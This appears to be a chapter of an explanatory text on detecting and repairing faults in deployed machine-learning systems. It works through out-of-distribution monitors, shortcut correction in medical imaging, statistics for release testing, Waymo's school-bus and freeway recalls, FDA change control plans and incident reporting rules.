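When engineers can't describe the dangerous situation, they can use a runtime monitor to check for inputs unlike the training data. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, one monitor compares the neurons an input activates with activation patterns from training, and another refers inputs that may belong to a new category to a person.

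A simple monitor might record the average output μ of each neuron on the training images and how much it usually varies, σ. For a new image with outputs *a*, it calculates:

unfamiliarity = average of ((*a* − μ) / σ)²

Suppose two neurons have average outputs of 2 and 1, which usually vary by 1 and 0.5. If an image produces outputs of 5 and 1, its score is (9 + 0) / 2 = 4.5. If only 5 percent of ordinary images score above 3, the engineers could set the limit at 3, and the monitor would send this image to a person.

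For a hospital with 2,000 scans a month, a 5 percent false alarm rate means 100 extra readings a month, which may be acceptable. The monitor could also have revealed the problem with the new scanner on the first day if it had flagged half the scans instead of one in 20.

A car would need a far lower rate than that. If it checks ten images a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm in 10,000 checks would mean 3.6 false alarms an hour. Braking each time would be dangerous, and asking for remote assistance would soon overwhelm the agents.

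Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using a slower model, trained on general images and text, for unfamiliar scenes such as a burning vehicle next to a clear lane. The sensors would find nothing in the way, but the model can recognise the fire and suggest turning round. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow to control the car in real time, so they could not help if a child ran into the road.

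An unfamiliarity monitor also can't detect a shortcut. An X-ray with a chest drain looks exactly like many of the training images.

### Retraining on collected failures

Retraining is slower but can change how the model responds to cases nobody has listed. Going by Waymo's 2025 account, the company does it in a loop:

1. A program called the Critic searches the driving records for poor behaviour.
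2. Waymo generates better ways to handle each event and uses them as training examples.
3. It runs the retrained driving model in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

In the simulator, other road users react to the car, so the model can learn from the consequences of a manoeuvre. The simulator can also create scenes that the fleet has rarely encountered. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) showed simulated snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The San Antonio car drove into real floodwater two months later, so being able to simulate a danger doesn't mean that the cars have learned to avoid it.

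Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model "risks 'grading its own homework.'" But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they could share a blind spot. If that model misjudges the depth of water, the car may drive in and the Critic may not flag the error. Reports from passengers and the public, which Waymo also uses, help because they don't depend on the model. A shared blind spot could show up as a car that handles the simulated scenes well but repeats the mistake on the road.

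### Rebalancing the training data

When a model has learned a shortcut, the developer needs cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because more data like the original training set will only reinforce it.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested rebalancing on chest X-rays. They chose training images in which 95 percent of the patients were either men with fluid around the lungs or women without it, so a network could predict fluid from sex. On test images with the opposite pattern, the network's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing, which here meant repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until they were as common as the others, raised the AUC to 0.84. It also raised the AUC on the ordinary test images from 0.79 to 0.88.

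The network still contained information about sex after rebalancing, so good accuracy on reversed data does not prove that the shortcut has gone. A simple classifier given the internal values that the network used to predict fluid could identify the patient's sex 85 percent of the time before rebalancing and 67 percent after it. Adding a penalty for any statistical link between these values and sex reduced this to 54 percent, close to chance. The penalty barely changed the AUC on X-rays, but it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 on retinal images with an artificial shortcut.

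*Stable but Wrong* (2026) also reports partial success in an experiment with everyday photographs. Adding a meaningless patch to an image changed the network's answer 33.5 percent of the time. Training on counterexamples reduced this to about 10 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a network that had never learned to use the patch as a shortcut.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers can also correct a model's reasons directly. Photographs of harmless moles often have a plaster in them, so a skin-cancer model may learn that a plaster means there is no cancer. A method called "right for the right reasons" has someone mark the plaster in each image, then penalises the model for being sensitive to the marked pixels:

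total loss = *L* + λ × sum of *m*ᵢ(∂*L* / ∂*x*ᵢ)²

Here *L* is the usual loss, *m*ᵢ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one marked pixel has a gradient of 3 and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.9. Reducing the gradient to 1 cuts the penalty to 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore the plaster and use other evidence.

Another method suppresses the direction that represents plasters inside the network. A simple classifier finds this direction by comparing the internal values *a* for images with and without plasters. The software then moves each image along the direction *h* until it has the average value for images without plasters:

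*a*′ = *a* + γ*h*

Suppose the first of two internal numbers in a model represents plasters and averages 1 in images without them. If an image has the values (4, 3), replacing the 4 with 1 stops the plaster signal from reaching the later layers. This is much quicker than retraining the model.

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combines both methods in a four-step procedure. The developer finds a suspicious cue, locates it in the images, corrects the model, and tests it on images with the cue pasted in. Software does much of the searching and marking. On X-rays of children's hands, for example, it revealed that a model was using the letter "L" that radiographers place beside the left hand. Because all the images had been scaled to show hands of similar size, the letter was bigger in images of younger children.

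The table shows some of their results for skin lesions. One shortcut was real plasters, and the other was text that the researchers added to the training images of one class. "Attention" is the share of the heatmap that fell on the shortcut.

| Network and shortcut | Correction | Attention | Accuracy with the shortcut pasted in | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, plaster | None | 45.5% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
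| | Penalty | 14.3% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| | Suppressed direction | 41.9% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-18, text | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| | Penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| | Suppressed direction | 33.6% | 34.4% | 89.1% |

For the text shortcut, the penalty raised accuracy by 40 points on images with the text and lowered it by 4.7 points on the originals. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if misleading text appeared in more than about a tenth of a clinic's images. Suppressing the direction had almost no effect on the text shortcut. The loss on original images can be much smaller. When Pahde and colleagues used penalties to correct VGG-16 for skin markings, plasters and rulers in turn, accuracy on those images fell by only 0.2 points.

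Heatmaps did not reliably show whether a correction had worked. The penalty cut VGG-16's attention to the added text from 76 to 12 percent, but accuracy on images with the text rose only from 19 to 32 percent. In a third network, a method that trains the model to tolerate the shortcut raised that accuracy from 30 to 79 percent while attention to the text stayed about the same. A developer should therefore judge a correction by pasting the shortcut into new images and counting the errors.

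Suppression can also remove useful information, which Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, call "collateral damage". They reduced it by suppressing the direction only in images that seemed to contain the shortcut. On endoscopy images without the shortcut, accuracy was 97 percent with this selective method and 83 percent when they suppressed the direction in every image. On chest X-rays, the figures were 81 and 72 percent. The X-ray shortcut was extra brightness, which has no outline to mark, so a penalty on marked pixels wouldn't have been possible.

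Other recent methods avoid retraining. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (King, 2025) finds the regions a model relies on too heavily by comparing it with two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. Weakening those regions during use narrowed the performance gap between groups. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats the chest-drain shortcut as a calibration problem, because the model is overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without. If 80 percent of the training patients with drains had a collapsed lung, a score of 80 percent for a new patient with a drain may reflect only the drain. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains can correct for this, provided the hospital knows who has a drain.

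### Choosing a correction

A hospital or car company usually has to contain a fault before it knows the cause. The lasting correction depends on the diagnosis.

| Cause | First containment | Lasting correction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from the training data | Keep the system away from places where it is likely | Retrain on real failures and simulated variations | Good results on new real cases, as well as simulated ones |
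| Changed conditions, such as a new scanner | Stop using the software on the affected images | Restore the old settings, or retrain on the new images | Sensitivity and calibration on images from the new scanner |
| Shortcut | Have a person read the cases where the cue could mislead | Rebalance the data or penalise reliance on the cue | Accuracy for every combination of cue and disease |
| Wrong priorities between goals | Add a rule that overrides the model | Change the importance of each goal and retrain | Fewer dangerous choices in simulated conflicts, without much more needless braking |
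| Badly chosen alarm threshold | Move the threshold | Set it on the hospital's own data and review it regularly | Missed cases, false alarms and the staff's response rate |
| Repeated confusion of two classes | Have a person or second system check those answers | Retrain on such cases, or repair the weights | New failures corrected, and a count of regressions |

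## Checking a repair and releasing it

Suppose the developer has retrained the nodule software on images from the hospital's new scanner, and the new version finds all 12 nodules that the old one missed. This is weak evidence that the repair works, because nobody would propose a repair that failed on the cases that prompted it. The hospital still has to find out whether the new version catches other nodules of the same kind and whether it now misses any that the old version found.

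### The release procedure

A careful release has six steps:

1. Rerun the original failures, using the scans exactly as the software first received them. If the new version misses one, the repair has failed. If it finds them all, it may only have memorised them.
2. Test similar cases that nobody used in the repair, such as 200 scans that the developer set aside before starting.
3. Run regression tests, in which the old and new versions process the same large collection of past cases and engineers examine every case where they differ.
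4. Release in stages. The new version runs silently, then supports a few radiologists, then the whole department.
5. Monitor the new version for missed nodules, false marks and changes in how often it flags a scan.
6. Withdraw it if it breaks a limit that the hospital set before the release.

Suppose that in 5,000 past scans, the new version corrects 40 errors and introduces 15. It makes 25 fewer errors overall, but if 11 of the 15 new errors involve nodules close to the heart, the repair has created a weakness that the total doesn't show. Even if a regression test on 1,000 previously correct scans finds no new errors, the new version may still misread up to 3 in 1,000 such scans, which is about 70 a year for a hospital with 2,000 scans a month. The test collection should include the failures that prompted earlier repairs, or an old fault could return unnoticed.

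### Why a rare failure takes 30,000 encounters to check

Suppose a driverless car wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in 10,000 encounters. If a repair did nothing, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure would be (1 − 0.0001)^*n*:

- 10,000 encounters: 37 percent
- 20,000 encounters: 14 percent
- 30,000 encounters: 5 percent

It therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters, as the rule of three implies, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

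Even this assumes that engineers know the old failure rate well. The evidence is much weaker if they saw only one failure in 10,000 encounters before the repair and none in 30,000 after it. If the repair had no effect, a single failure in those 40,000 encounters would fall in the first 10,000 a quarter of the time. If they had seen ten failures in 100,000 encounters before the repair, the chance that an ineffective repair would still be followed by 30,000 clean encounters, given ten failures in total, would be (100/130)^10, or about 7 percent.

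A test that allows no failures also rejects many good repairs. Engineers can allow one or two failures if they run a longer test. An unchanged car has about a 5 percent chance of passing the test in each row of this table.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the repair halves the failure rate | Chance of passing if it cuts the rate by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
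| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

Collecting this evidence takes longer with a staged release. If each car meets two stopped school buses a day, a first stage of 150 cars would need 100 school days to reach 30,000 encounters, while a fleet of 3,000 would need five. The first stage can therefore reveal only a serious mistake. The company might withdraw the new version if it fails at least twice in the first 3,000 encounters, which would take ten school days. Under this rule, a version that fails as often as the old one would be withdrawn about 4 percent of the time, one that fails twice as often 12 percent of the time, and one that fails ten times as often 80 percent of the time.

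The company also has to decide what will replace a version it withdraws. Going back to the old software brings back the old fault, so the safer choice may be to keep the cars away from school buses.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how an update led some of its cars to pass school buses. The software was already designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A version dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, when some cars were stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

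This was a regression, because the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Replaying earlier stops at school buses with the new version might have revealed it, if the simulated traffic was realistic enough to trigger the wrong prediction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause while investigating an increase in such events |
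| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last car's update. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The car could still wrongly predict that it was blocking the bus, but it was no longer supposed to act on that prediction.

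In *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Shepardson (2025) quotes Waymo as saying the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", which is a weaker claim than saying they had solved the problem.

### Whether the school-bus repair failed

In late November 2025, the Austin Independent School District wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. But that was the first day of a 12-day rollout, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software.

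The rollout can't explain a violation on 1 December. The district said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it while students were boarding (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December.

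The number of violations rose by five in about eight weeks, perhaps five of them school weeks. At the earlier rate, one would expect seven or eight in that period, and if the rate hadn't changed, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer. Austin's figures therefore don't show that the repair made much difference, though they don't rule out an improvement, especially if Waymo was driving more.

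On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which NHTSA says "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency kept the total confidential.

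A majority of incidents happening after the repair doesn't mean that they became more frequent, because the period after the repair was longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most would have happened after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. To tell whether the rate fell, NHTSA would need the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses the cars met.

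At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause from the fault Waymo described in the recall. On 12 January the car stopped and asked for help, and a remote agent wrongly told it that there was no school bus with active signals. For the other incidents, engineers could check whether the software had again concluded that the car was blocking someone. If it had, and the car moved for that reason, the repair failed. If it hadn't, they would have to look for another cause. Here, being able to read an intermediate result inside the driving system would help more than a general explanation of its behaviour.

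Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has had no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). More than 20 school weeks without a citation would be very unlikely if the cars were still breaking the law as often as in autumn 2025. Their behaviour has therefore probably improved, provided that schools and police are still recording violations and issuing citations as before. But the improvement may come from changes Waymo made after the recall.

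The November update probably corrected the fault Waymo had found, at least in part, but didn't make the cars reliably stop for school buses. A release test should therefore count every bus that a car wrongly passes, whatever the cause. Waymo could also have contained the danger without knowing the cause. In an email sent for NHTSA on 24 November 2025, Topka (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). There could be little evidence about the update a week after its rollout, so granting the district's request was the safer choice.

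### The freeway construction recall

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones again after two rounds of corrections. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations and cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

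Waymo gave two causes for its cars entering construction zones. The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding another hazard. The two causes need different tests. For the first, engineers can vary the signs, cones and lighting and measure whether the software detects the closure. For the second, they must place a correctly detected closure next to another hazard, such as a slow lorry, and check which one the car avoids.

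Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and finished updating the fleet by 29 June.

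In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways starting 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which it said had continued after earlier restrictions and corrections. The ban covers driverless testing as well as the public service, and the DMV will lift it only after Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

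The ban applies only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company said the pause would let it evaluate performance and that testing with trained specialists would continue (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

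The case against the repair is stronger here than with the school buses, because the June software was supposed to prevent this type of entry. The software may still have reduced the number of entries. The recall filing doesn't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

Even with that number, engineers would have to count carefully. The seven cars on 18 May weren't seven independent failures if they met the same layout and made the same mistake. For the same reason, 30,000 clean passes of one well-marked closure would show little about how the cars would handle a different one. A better test would use many different closures. The company could then resume driving on a few freeways before opening the rest.

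California already requires companies to test in stages before they can apply to deploy their cars. Under rules approved in April 2026, manufacturers test first with a safety driver and then without one, and ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Manufacturers must also submit a safety case. The mileage requirement can expose a poor system, but it can't establish that a failure is rare. For example, if a car met a freeway construction closure once every 1,000 miles, it would meet only 50 in 50,000 miles.

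### Medical changes approved in advance

US carmakers can generally update vehicle software without asking NHTSA first, but a medical device maker usually needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This gives the FDA a chance to catch bad repairs, though waiting for authorisation can also delay useful ones.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain future changes together with the device. Congress wrote this option into law at the end of 2022. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer for three things:

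- a description of the specific changes it intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass marks and how users will learn of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

For the nodule software, a plan might work like this:

| Change | What the manufacturer may do |
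|---|---|
| Retrain on images from a new scanner | Release it if the plan includes this change and the new version passes every test |
| Retrained version fails the test for small nodules | It can't release that version under the plan |
| Lower the pass mark for small nodules | Ask the FDA to authorise a revised plan |
| Use software authorised for adults on children | Apply for a new authorisation |

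The manufacturer must choose the tests and pass marks in the plan before it sees the results, so it can't relax them afterward to let a disappointing repair pass. But the tests can miss problems that the test data doesn't cover. If the manufacturer has no images from a hospital with unusual scanner settings, the new version could pass every test and fail there. The plan also covers only changes to the device. When the hospital's new scanner began smoothing images differently, the nodule software stayed the same, so the plan would not have required a test.

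The FDA authorised an early plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, which helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. PathAI develops AISight Dx, software that pathologists use to make diagnoses from digital images of tissue. In June 2025, the company announced that the FDA had cleared the software with a plan for adding scanners, displays, file formats and web browsers. PathAI can make these changes without a new submission if it validates them in the agreed way. Such changes are easier to check than a retrained diagnostic model, because engineers can compare the image on a new display with the original, whereas retraining might change the model's answer for any patient.

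### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before the addition. Between the addition and late 2025, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and harmful events, and at least ten people were injured.

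Some reports describe serious harm, including leaks of the fluid around the brain and a punctured skull base. Two patients who had strokes after operations sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi had misled their surgeons about where the instruments were and that AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that no credible evidence linked TruDi or its AI to the injuries, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

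Integra is right that the reports don't establish a cause. Anyone can allege a malfunction in a report, and a surgeon can injure an artery even when the navigation system is accurate. Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25, but if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would be about the same. Publicity about AI might also make people more likely to report a problem.

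But the lack of proof doesn't show that the change was safe. Investigators could replay the records of the disputed operations with the software from before and after the change, and compare the instrument positions each version displays with the patient's scans. If only the newer version showed the instrument in the wrong place, they would have good evidence of a regression. If both versions did, they would look instead at how staff had aligned the scan with the patient's head, or at the tracking equipment. This requires the hospital to keep the scans, the tracking data and the software version.

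### Reporting incidents

Companies and hospitals in the United States have to report some incidents, but the rules for the two fields differ.

| | Driverless cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | The company operating the cars | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals; doctors may report voluntarily |
| What triggers a report | Mainly a crash | A death, a serious injury or, for manufacturers, a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again |
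| Usual time limit | Five days for a serious crash | 30 days for manufacturers, or 10 working days for hospitals |

Reporting deadlines are shorter for cars than for medical devices, and it is usually clear that a crash has happened. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. California's new rules give companies 72 hours to send the DMV details of an incident, or 24 hours if the case has priority, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. A medical manufacturer has five working days to report when it must act urgently to prevent serious harm.

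The medical rules are broader in one respect, because they can require a report of a dangerous malfunction even if nobody is hurt. Federal crash reporting doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, its records contained one incident from the media and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that similar incidents had probably occurred, since the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

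A hospital can report a malfunction only if someone notices it, and a doctor who diagnoses a cancer months after a clear scan may not suspect that the software missed it. A complete report should include the software version, what the person using it saw, and how much the system was used, measured in miles driven, school buses encountered or operations performed. Without that measure of use, no one can tell from the number of incidents whether a repair has reduced the risk.

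Independent observation can fill some of the gaps. The school buses in Austin had their own cameras, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo. Similarly, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's output, and check which patients with clear scans later develop cancer.
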